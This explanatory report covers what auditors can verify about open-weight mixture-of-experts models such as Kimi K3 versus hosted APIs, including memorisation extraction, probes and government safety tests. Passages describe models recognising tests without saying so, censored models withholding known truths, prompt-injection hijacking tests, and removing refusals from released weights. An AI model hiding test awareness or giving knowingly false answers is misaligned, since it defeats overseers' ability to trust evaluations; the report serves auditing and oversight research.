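# Open-weight release of very large mixture-of-experts models, and what outside auditors can verify that hosted APIs hide

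## What is published when a model's weights are released, and what does a hosted API add?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most of it is numbers called weights, or parameters, which are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Some developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run the model. Others keep them private and sell access through a hosted API, which lets users send prompts to a model running on someone else's machines.

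*Kimi K2* (2025), a report from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, describes a model with 1 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 followed in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on model architectures, lists K3 as the largest open-weight release at that time. When Moonshot launched K3, it ranked two proprietary models higher, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

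The difference in access matters most to auditors, meaning people or bodies independent of the developer who test claims about a model or a service. An auditor with the weights has the model itself, while one with only an API key gets whatever the operator's service lets through. Working out which claims an outsider can check by each route requires knowing what the weights are and what a service adds.

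### From prompt to answer

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 160,000 entries in K3). K3 then looks up a vector, a list of 7,168 numbers, for each token and passes the vectors through 93 layers. In each layer, attention mixes information from other positions in the text into each token's vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector on its own.

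After the last layer the model computes a score $z_i$ for every entry $i$ in the vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If one token is three times as likely as another at $T = 1$, it is nine times as likely at $T = 0.5$. A second setting, top-p, excludes unlikely tokens. The software keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to $p$, then draws only from those. It appends the drawn token to the text and runs the stack again for the next one, until it draws a token that marks the end of the text.

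The weights determine the score of each possible next token, but whoever runs the model chooses the temperature and top-p cut-off used to sample from those scores. Two runs of one model on the same prompt can therefore differ, and part of the behaviour that users see comes from settings outside the weights. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, reports that the company tested K3 at temperature 1.0, with top-p at 0.95 for single-step tasks and 1.0 for agentic tasks, where the model works through many steps with tools.

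### The mixture-of-experts layer

In each layer of a dense model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network, so a bigger network means more computation for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer holds many feed-forward networks, called experts, but runs only a few of them on each token, so the model can grow without a proportional increase in computation per token.

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) set out the form that current models still follow. The layer has $n$ experts $E_1, \dots, E_n$ and a small gating network $G$, now usually called the router. For a token's vector $x$, the output is

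$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} G(x)_i \, E_i(x)$$

Most of the $n$ numbers in $G(x)$ are zero. Where $G(x)_i = 0$, expert $i$ contributes nothing and the software can skip it.

Take a layer with four experts, of which the router selects $k = 2$.

1. The router multiplies the token's vector by its own small matrix and gets one score per expert, say 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4.
2. It keeps the two highest, experts 1 and 3, and sets the rest to zero.
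3. It rescales the two remaining scores so that they add up to 1: $0.9/1.5 = 0.6$ and $0.6/1.5 = 0.4$.
4. Experts 1 and 3 process the vector. Suppose that their outputs are $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 5)$.
5. The layer adds them up with the router's weights: $0.6 \times (10, 0) + 0.4 \times (0, 5) = (6, 2)$.

Experts 2 and 4 were not used. If each expert has 100 parameters, the layer has 400 total parameters but only 200 active ones, not counting the router's. If expert 4 had scored 0.61 instead of 0.4, it would have replaced expert 3 entirely, and the output would have changed abruptly.

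K3 works the same way on a much larger scale. As Botao Deng explains in freeCodeCamp's *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* (2026), the first of its 93 layers is dense, and each of the other 92 has its own router and its own pool of 896 experts, from which the router selects 16 for each token. Expert 7 in one layer is therefore unrelated to expert 7 in the next. Experts specialise to some extent through training, but their roles need not match labels like "Python" or "history". The settings file released with the weights, which SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* reproduces in large part, shows that the router scores each expert separately from 0 to 1 and rescales the scores of the selected experts, as in the toy example.

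Moonshot made three changes to the basic layer. Two shared experts process every token, whatever the router selects. The selected experts work on a shortened vector, a design from *LatentMoE* (2026): a matrix $W_\downarrow$ compresses the token's 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before the experts run, and a matrix $W_\uparrow$ expands the sum again afterwards. Halving the vector halves the traffic between chips, and the designers can spend the saving on more experts. Finally, K3 adds a correction to each expert's score when it ranks them, so that no expert sits idle or overloaded. The correction affects which experts win and has no effect on the weight $p_i$ that a winner gets. With $T_{16}$ for the set of 16 winners and $S_1, S_2$ for the shared experts, the layer computes, in outline,

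$$y = S_1(x) + S_2(x) + W_\uparrow \, \mathrm{Norm}\Big( \sum_{i \in T_{16}} p_i \, E_i(W_\downarrow x) \Big)$$

where $\mathrm{Norm}$ rescales the sum to a steady size.

The model card and the abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), both give 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters. The newsletter arxiviq, in *Kimi K3*, cites the full report's more precise figures of 2.78 trillion and 104.2 billion. A reader can come close to the total by counting only the parameters in the routed experts. Each routed expert has three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters. There are 896 × 92 = 82,432 such experts, which makes 2.72 trillion parameters. Each token passes through 1,472 of them, or about 49 billion parameters. The other 55 billion or so active parameters are in parts that every token uses, such as attention and the shared experts.

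The next token may need a different set of experts, so all 2.8 trillion parameters have to be readily available. Moonshot recommends serving the model on 64 or more accelerator chips.

### What the download contains

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and made it available the same day through its apps and API. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot promised to release the weights by 27 July. SemiAnalysis dates the release to that day, while *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* gives 26 July. For about a week and a half, K3 was available only as a hosted model, and people outside the company had to guess at parts of it. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from that period, estimated the active parameters at 50 billion. That equals 16/896 of 2.8 trillion, a calculation that leaves out most of the parameters every token uses. The published figure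 was twice as high.

A release consists of large files that hold the weights, a settings file that describes how they fit together, and code that runs them. Readers can examine all of it without asking the developer. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* reports from K3's settings file that 69 of the model's attention layers use one mechanism and 24 use another. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) examines individual stored vectors. It counts 187 that steer a component of K3 that lets a layer draw on the outputs of much earlier layers. One of the 187 does nothing, because the first layer has no earlier layers to choose among and Moonshot's code skips the step.

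The files also fix the numerical precision. Moonshot stores the routed experts in a four-bit format, with a common scale for each group of 32 numbers, and keeps attention and the shared experts at higher precision. Storing parameters at lower precision to save memory and cost is called quantization, and developers often do it after training. Moonshot trained K3 with the four-bit format from the start of fine-tuning, so the four-bit version is the one it finished and tested.

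The model card lists no training data among the things Moonshot released. This is the usual difference between open weights and open source. Open-source software comes with the source code needed to rebuild the program. The equivalent for a language model would be the training data and training code, along with a licence that permits free use and modification. With the weights alone, an outsider can run, study and alter the finished model but cannot recreate it. People use the two terms loosely. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) called K3 open-source on 18 July, before its weights were released.

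### One request through a hosted service

A hosted service can add many steps between the user and the model. The common ones are below. Not every service uses all of them, the order varies, and an operator doesn't have to disclose which ones it uses.

1. The service checks the account: a key, a means of payment, perhaps the user's identity or country. It may reserve some functions for approved customers. This step vanishes when an auditor runs the weights.
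2. It puts a system prompt in front of the user's text, with instructions that the user may not be able to see. The auditor writes this text or leaves it out.
3. An input filter, often a smaller model, examines the prompt and can block it. This vanishes.
4. The service chooses the model. One advertised name can cover several versions, and some services pass certain requests to a different model, which the industry calls a fallback. This vanishes too, since the auditor has loaded one particular set of files.
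5. The model runs, on software and at a numerical precision that the operator has picked. With the weights, the auditor picks them.
6. Sampling settings shape the draw of each token. The operator may fix some of them and let users set the others; at launch Moonshot offered K3 only at its highest level of reasoning effort. The auditor controls every one.
7. An output filter reads the answer and can cut or replace it. This vanishes.
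8. The service decides how much of the model's reasoning to show. Many current models write a long working text before they answer, and an operator can pass it on, summarise it or withhold it. Moonshot's API returns K3's reasoning in a field of its own. An auditor with the weights sees every token the model produces.

Running the downloaded weights bypasses every provider filter, meaning every check outside the model that blocks, changes or reroutes a request or an answer. The model itself can still decline requests. These refusals come from training, so they are part of the weights.

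From outside, a model's own behaviour can be hard to tell apart from what the hosted API adds, and the footnotes of Moonshot AI's model card show how those additions get into published scores. On an in-house coding test of 80 tasks, some of which concern cybersecurity, Moonshot counted 13 fallbacks and 1 refusal for Claude Fable 5, and 10 refusals that "entered GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber guard". Claude Fable 5's score of 76.9 on that test therefore describes the model together with its fallback arrangement, and the table doesn't show what the model would have scored alone. Moonshot sells a competing product, but this disclosure works in its rivals' favour.

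A deployed system needs more than the weights. Moonshot trained K3 to rely on its own earlier reasoning. In an example from the model card, a user asks for three random numbers, and K3 lists five in its reasoning but gives only the first three in its answer. When the user then asks for the other two, K3 can give them only if the user's software has sent the earlier reasoning back along with the visible answer. Moonshot warns that output can become highly unstable when software drops this reasoning, even though the weights are unchanged.

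Publishing the weights also lets other companies serve the model as third-party hosts, each making its own choices at every step above. Moonshot's own API is the first-party host of K3. NVIDIA offers K3 as a trial service under its own terms. Featherless AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists the model in an eight-bit format with room for 32,000 tokens, where Moonshot's card gives four-bit weights and a little over a million tokens. Those differences are visible on the listing. An auditor who suspects undisclosed ones can run the published weights under known settings, as a reference copy, and compare the host's answers with its output. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for a model whose weights stay private, because they have no reference copy.

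The same distinction applies to claims about K3. Anyone who downloads the files can check whether each MoE layer has 896 experts by counting them. The download by itself can't establish whether Moonshot's own API runs exactly those files with nothing in front of them, because that is a claim about the service. Claims about what Moonshot trained K3 on are a third kind, since they concern what the company did before the files or the service existed.

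## What can an auditor measure with the weights that an API does not show?

The simplest hosted APIs return only text. Some services also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to tokens. Others offer fine-tuning, in which the operator trains a private copy of the model on examples the customer uploads, without handing over the weights. The table compares these kinds of access with having the full weights.

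| Test | Text only | Text with log-probabilities | Fine-tuning interface | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a chosen passage | Estimate from many samples | Exact, if the service scores every token of a text that the user supplies | Estimate from many samples, before and after training | Exact, in one pass |
| Activations (the model's internal vectors) | No | No | No | Yes, at every layer |
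| Choice of experts for each token | No | No | No | Yes |
| Further training | No | No | Yes, within the operator's rules and behind its filters | Yes, as far as the hardware allows |
| Repeating a test on an identical copy | Only on the operator's word | Only on the operator's word | Only on the operator's word | Yes, by comparing file hashes |

Black-box access lets an auditor see only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access also lets them inspect and alter its internals. A fine-tuning interface falls in between, because the customer can change the weights but can't see them.

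### The probability of a passage

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model has stored a passage from a book. They give the model the text $x$ that comes just before the passage and ask how likely it is to continue with exactly the next 50 tokens, $y_1, \dots, y_{50}$. That probability is a product with one factor per token:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{50} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) = \exp\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{50} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\Big)$$

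If the fifty per-token factors have a geometric mean of 0.9, their product is $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$, however the individual factors vary. Their natural logarithms average about $-0.105$ and sum to about $-5.27$.

An auditor who sees only text has to sample repeatedly, and the passage appears on average once in about 194 samples. After 194 samples, there is still a 37% chance of not having seen it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 580 samples. Measuring its probability with a standard error of a tenth of the true value takes roughly 19,000.

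An auditor with the weights can score the passage in one pass through the model, because the whole text is already known and the model doesn't have to write it token by token. The model computes scores for the next token at every position at once. The software then looks up the probability of the true token at each of the 50 positions and adds the logarithms. Researchers call this teacher forcing.

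An API that returns log-probabilities allows the same calculation if it scores text the user supplies. If it lists only the few most likely next tokens, the auditor has to make 50 requests, one per position, and the calculation fails at the first position where the true token isn't on the list.

A text-only auditor who sets the temperature to zero can miss a passage that the model is able to reproduce. At that setting the model always takes the likeliest token, which is called greedy decoding, so a single request shows whether the passage comes out. If even one token of the passage is not the model's top choice, the output diverges from it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example of a passage that greedy decoding misses, although ordinary sampling would produce it with a probability of 0.1431, or about one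 time in seven.

### Memorised books

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applies the one-pass calculation to 200 books and 14 models. The books came from Books3, a torrented collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and others used as training data. The researchers drew 100 at random and picked the other 100 themselves, including popular titles, obscure ones and works by the plaintiffs in a copyright case against Meta.

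One study divided each book into overlapping windows of 100 tokens, each starting ten characters after the last. It gave the model the first 50 tokens of each window and computed the probability of the other 50. It assumed top-k sampling with $k = 40$, which draws each token from the 40 most likely, and counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. *The Great Gatsby* takes about 27,000 windows. At the threshold probability, an auditor who could see only the model's output text would need around 1,000 samples per window, or about 27 million for that novel. The whole study took the equivalent of 394 days of computing on one GPU.

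Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. On average it had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages sampled from Books3, but 90.89% of the first *Harry Potter* novel lay in passages that it would reproduce with a probability of at least 1%, and 43.26% in passages that it would reproduce with a probability of at least 50%. For the older Llama 1 65B, these figures were 25.48% and 4.40%. *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the plaintiffs, stayed below 0.4% in every model.

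The 14 models belong to the Llama 1 to 3.1, Pythia, DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Phi 4 families. All are dense, and the largest named in the results has about 72 billion parameters. The calculation works the same way on an MoE model, because the last layer still produces a score for every token. But the percentages can't be applied to MoE models, since even dense models of similar size differed widely on the same book. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, while Qwen 2.5 72B covered only 5.8%.

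Cooper and colleagues checked whether a good model could simply guess such passages by testing text that the models can't have memorised. In books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended, no passage came close to the threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations. Microsoft's Phi 4 had not trained on whole copyrighted books, and the only passages from one such book that could be extracted from it were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible.

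The researchers also tested whether they could extract a whole book rather than fragments. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search, which keeps several of the most likely continuations at each step. After that, they gave the model only the chapter headings and its own output. It generated the whole 304-page *Harry Potter* novel with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. They call this an extreme case, and most of the books they tested are nothing like it.

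The 0.1% threshold was deliberately cautious. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, asked how improbable a passage can be and still count as evidence of memorisation. They paired four books from Llama 3.1's training data with newer books by the same authors. The highest probability that any passage of the newer book reached became the bar for the older one, once they had removed quotations from earlier works. (The newer *Hunger Games* novel keeps quoting Poe's "The Raven".)

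For the 70B model, the probability thresholds were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. By that standard, it has memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and practically none of *Killer Instinct*. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to produce with 95% confidence. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With 100,000 samples per passage, only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* comes out word for word. An auditor who could only sample text, without seeing the probabilities, would miss most of what the model has stored.

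These bars are weaker evidence than they appear. Each rests on a single comparison book, so it has no known error rate, and a badly matched book would change it. The comparison matters even more for short passages. Cooper and colleagues found that the open model OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data, but also for about 1.8% of passages from articles written after its training, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was predictable text.

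### Further training

Elicitation means using prompts, tools, settings and further training to bring out what a model can do. Further training can reveal abilities that prompting misses, and it's the one test that auditors can run on some closed models almost as well as on open ones.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained three models to expand plot summaries into prose. They trained GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro through their makers' interfaces, and the open-weight MoE model DeepSeek-V3.1 through a separate training service. They tested the models on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors, drawing 100 completions for each excerpt.

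Before the training, matches of five words or more in GPT-4o's output covered 7.36% of a book on average, and the longest verbatim stretch was 26 words. After training, the models reproduced up to 85 to 90% of some books that were not in the new training data, including verbatim stretches of more than 460 words. The choice of novelist hardly mattered. Training on Haruki Murakami's novels led the models to reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors, and training on Virginia Woolf's, which are out of copyright, worked about as well in a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on machine-written stories recovered very little text. Most likely, the text was already in the weights and the training restored access to it.

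The coverage figures make the copying look more extensive than it was. In the runs that tested other authors' books, 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in matches of 50 or more. The researchers estimated the rate of chance matches by scoring test books against unrelated ones. That rate was well below their results, but a single five-word match is still weak evidence of copying. The evidence for *Coraline* is much stronger because GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of the book in stretches of 50 words or more.

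With a fine-tuning interface, the model's outputs also still pass through the operator's service. Google's output filters lowered some of Gemini's scores, so those scores depend on both what the model remembers and what the filter blocks. The customer also has to start from whatever version the operator offers. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, in two versions, one from before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant and one from after it, so Liu and colleagues could test the same books on both. The early version recited them readily and the assistant hardly at all. After further training on Murakami, most of the recitation came back, which is good evidence that the assistant training had hidden the memories without deleting them.

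### Reading activations

The commonest tool for reading activations is the linear probe, which looks for a direction in which a layer's vectors differ between two kinds of text. For each layer,

$$v = \frac{\bar h_{\text{test}} - \bar h_{\text{use}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{test}} - \bar h_{\text{use}} \rVert}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = v \cdot h$$

where $\bar h_{\text{test}}$ is the average activation on prompts that look like tests and $\bar h_{\text{use}}$ the average on prompts that look like ordinary use. If the averages are $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, the difference is $(2, 0)$ and the probe is $(1, 0)$. A new prompt with activation $(2.5, 4)$ then scores 2.5, closer to the test prompts' 3 than to the ordinary prompts' 1.

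Auditors care whether a model recognises a test because it might then behave better, and its answer needn't mention that it noticed. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built 480 probes for one model, one for each combination of six sets of examples and 80 layers, and kept the best from each set for further checks. With so many probes, some will do well by luck or by picking up something trivial, so the study compared them with random directions and with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens.

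*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used the same kind of probe on models of different sizes, and *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) applied it to 11 models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 families. The 2026 study built its probes from the tokens of short answers but scored them on whole prompts, so it warns against reading a positive score as "more test-like".

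AUC, the usual measure of a probe, is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines test awareness that a model doesn't put into words. The best of its ten probes reached a median AUC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Another scored 0.931 on one benchmark but had a median of 0.485, so an auditor who tried it only on that benchmark would have overestimated it. For now, such probe results can justify further investigation, but they can't certify that a model was unaware it was being tested.

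*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tested probes that separate true from false statements on five MoE models. The probe error was 0.044 on Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, which has 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones. The study's fitted curve for that family gives an error of 0.028 at the model's total size and 0.089 at its active size. The error on a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion total and 4 billion active parameters also fell between the curve's values for its total and active sizes, and both models' errors were closer to the value for total size. So an MoE model is about as easy to probe as a dense model from the same family with somewhat fewer parameters than the MoE model's total.

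That is encouraging, but only two of the five models had a dense family to compare with, and the largest had 48 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has nearly 60 times as many.

Work on suppressed knowledge has the same limit. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese models that give false answers on some political subjects but occasionally give correct ones, which means that they contain knowledge that their answers usually leave out. The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions, kept 100 that a Qwen3 model answered especially badly, and used 90 of them as the test, matched with more than 1,500 facts. They used white-box methods only on two Qwen3 models that fit on a single graphics chip. For three much bigger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, they used only methods that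 don't read the internals.

White-box access mattered less than one might expect. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements did well at detecting the Qwen3 models' falsehoods, but so did asking the model to judge its own answer, which came close to what an uncensored model achieved. The probes took less compute to run, however. The most reliable ways to draw out the truth were putting worked examples in the prompt, training the model further on general honesty data, and having it continue plain text outside its chat format. The last requires control over the exact text that reaches the model, which a chat API may not give. No method eliminated all the false answers.

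### What the experts' activity explains

Only MoE models make routing decisions. With K3's weights, an auditor can log which 16 experts each of the 92 routers selected for each token, and how much weight it gave each one. The log shows exactly which parameters were used to produce an answer, whether some experts go unused, and whether two prompts were routed through the same experts.

Explaining an answer from a log of the selected experts is much harder than recording the log. Each router can choose from about $7 \times 10^{33}$ sets of 16 experts, so a full path through the model will almost never repeat. The log also doesn't record the contributions of K3's shared experts and attention, which shape every answer and affect the choices of later routers. Even if an expert is selected whenever the prompt is about chemistry, that doesn't establish that it stores any knowledge of chemistry,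 because it may be responding to formulas or a style of writing.

An auditor can test whether an expert causes a behavior by switching it off in a local copy of the model and rerunning the same prompts. This gives better evidence than a correlation, but switching the expert off also changes the input to every later layer. Later routers may then pick different experts, so the effect can't be attributed to the missing expert alone.

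The probe results above come from activations and don't identify which experts produce a model's representations of truth or of being tested. It is an open question whether anyone can trace these representations to particular experts in a model with a trillion or more parameters.

### The same copy, twice

A file hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. If two auditors compute the same hashes for all the weight files, they have the same weights, and one can repeat the other's test years later. On a hosted API, they can identify the model only by its name, and the operator can change which model that name refers to.

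The hash identifies only the files. Two auditors with the same files can still get different results if they use different sampling settings, software, prompts or tools, so a test is repeatable only if its report lists these along with the hash.

### Two government tests of downloaded weights

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

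CAISI ran the weights on rented GPUs with the settings that DeepSeek recommends. To check its setup, it first reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It then ran nine benchmarks in five fields, using a list it had committed to in advance.

To combine the results, CAISI used a method from school testing. Each model has an ability $\theta_i$, each task has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the chance of success is

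$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, weighting every field equally, and converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 has about three times V4's odds of solving a given task.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
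|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 46% |

V4 kept up on well-known public tests but fell behind on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. DeepSeek may have chosen flattering benchmarks, or V4's training data may have included questions from the public tests, though the scores alone can't establish that it did. Either way, the two sides agree on how V4 performs on GPQA-Diamond, and their dispute is about which tests matter.

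Because CAISI had the weights, it could test V4 on PortBench's secret tasks using machines it controlled, so DeepSeek never saw the tasks.

The 32% in cybersecurity is the least reliable number in the table, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and estimated the rest. CAISI also says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, tools and token limits. It used the same tools and limits for every model, which makes the comparison fairer, though the tools may suit some models better than others.

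The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputed CAISI's chart, which the news site read as a claim that the gap between American and Chinese models is widening. It pointed out that an index from the firm Artificial Analysis shows a roughly constant gap, and added that CAISI probably has a political agenda of its own. In its text, CAISI says only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months, so the dispute is more about the trend than about where V4 stands. Anyone who doubts V4's placement can download the model and run other tests. But outsiders can't rerun or check PortBench, because CAISI hasn't published it, which keeps the test out of training data.

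GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, came out with even less to compare against. Z.ai released the weights on 16 June 2026 and published no results on cybersecurity, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in the material that a model works on. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, supplied all three:

- **Cybersecurity:** GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.
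- **Safeguards:** it refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.
- **Hijacking:** none of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded.

Anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals, so CAISI describes its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

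The report also shows how much elicitation matters. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which mostly tells the model how to format its answer. Without the prompt, scores were 5 to 10% lower, so an auditor who skipped the developer's instructions would have underrated the model even with the right files.

CAISI didn't query Z.ai's own API, and it warns that results there could differ, especially on safeguards. It ran the lower-precision version of the two published sets of weights because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users. In the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with the provider filters switched off. The public doesn't have access to those versions, so an ordinary outsider can repeat CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 but not its comparison with the American models.

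CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), published their first test results for Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a selection of cyber tests, which the institutes attribute to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. Its overall cyber rating is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, ExploitBench, and has a wider margin of error than the other models' ratings.

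K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark. If both GLM-5.2 runs used weight files with the same hashes, the difference between their scores has to come from the software, the test setup or chance.

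## What does it take to run a model of this size for an audit?

Anyone with enough disk space can download Kimi K3 and check its hashes. Running the model is harder, because all of it has to fit in the fast memory of accelerators, the chips (mostly GPUs) that do the calculations.

### Fitting K3 into memory

At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 TB. The actual download is somewhat bigger. In *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), the cloud company Hyperstack reports that the weights it downloaded measured 1,560.94 GB in 96 files.

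The difference comes from the storage format. Each group of 32 four-bit numbers shares an eight-bit scale, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per number. At that average, the 2.72 trillion parameters in the routed experts take up about 1,446 GB. The other 57 billion or so are mostly 16-bit numbers and add about 115 GB, bringing the total to 1,561 GB.

Here is how the files compare with the memory of one server with eight NVIDIA accelerators:

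| Accelerator | Memory of eight | Compared with K3's files |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 640 GB | 921 GB short |
| H200 | 1,128 GB | 433 GB short |
| B200 | 1,536 GB | 25 GB short |
| B300 | 2,304 GB | 743 GB spare |

The hosting company Spheron gives the same margins for the B200 and B300. The server needs the spare memory to store the state of every conversation in progress. In 69 of K3's layers that state has a fixed size, but in the other 24 it grows with every token. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of the widely used model-serving program vLLM, says that K3 "can barely fit" on a B300 server. It also lists eight of AMD's MI355X accelerators or 16 B200s as enough.

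Moonshot AI says it recommends 64 or more accelerators for efficiency, and the model can run on fewer. With the experts spread evenly over 64 accelerators, each one holds 14 of the 896 experts in every layer, which leaves most of its memory free for users' conversations. That free memory matters much less to an auditor running one list of prompts than to a company serving thousands of customers.

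Older chips also work if there are enough of them. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s in four servers. Twenty H100s have enough memory to hold the files, but Hyperstack's method splits every layer evenly across the chips, so the number of chips must divide both K3's 96 attention heads and the 7,168 numbers in each of its vectors. Only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 do, and with 16 chips, each one's share of the weights is too big for an H100.

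Hyperstack says that its cluster kept K3's full context of about a million tokens, but its log shows that the server reserved memory for only 140,352 tokens, shared among all requests. The server had still accepted the million-token setting. The reserved memory came to 3.62 GB per chip. A million tokens would take about 27 GB at the same rate, and each chip had 10.34 GB left. An auditor who relied on the advertised figure to plan long agent runs would run out of memory.

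### Why sparsity saves computation but not memory

K3 needs roughly one twenty-seventh of the computation of a dense model of its size, but it saves no memory, because the routers choose again for every token. Suppose that each router picked its 16 experts at random. The share of a layer's experts that at least one of $n$ tokens had used would be

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{16}{896}\right)^n$$

If the router chose experts at random, the share of experts used would be under 2% after one token, 84% after 100 and 99% after 256. Real routers don't choose at random, and neighbouring tokens may well share experts, so the real share probably grows more slowly. But a single long answer will still use a large part of the model.

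An auditor could keep the experts on disk and load them as needed. The 1,472 routed experts that one token uses take up about 26 GB. A fast solid-state drive reads perhaps 7 GB per second, so each token would take nearly four seconds, and a 20,000-token answer would take most of a day. Keeping the most frequently used experts in memory would help, but not enough to make a benchmark with hundreds of questions practical.

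### Other open releases

K3 already has a successor of the same size. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training after the initial stage, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of its weights on 5 November. The table compares both with two smaller models, using figures from Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* and from Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6 MXFP4*, the card of a community-made copy. Only K3's size was measured. The other sizes are calculated from the parameter count and the precision, so the real files are probably a little larger.

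| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,561 GB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | about 104 billion | about 1,560 GB, if the format is the same as K3's |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | about 1,020 GB at eight bits |
| Kimi K2.6 | about 1 trillion | about 32 billion | about 500 GB at four bits |

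MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Kimi K2.6 have almost the same number of parameters, but MiMo takes up about twice the space because Xiaomi published its weights at eight-bit precision. Precision matters as much as parameter count when an auditor chooses hardware.

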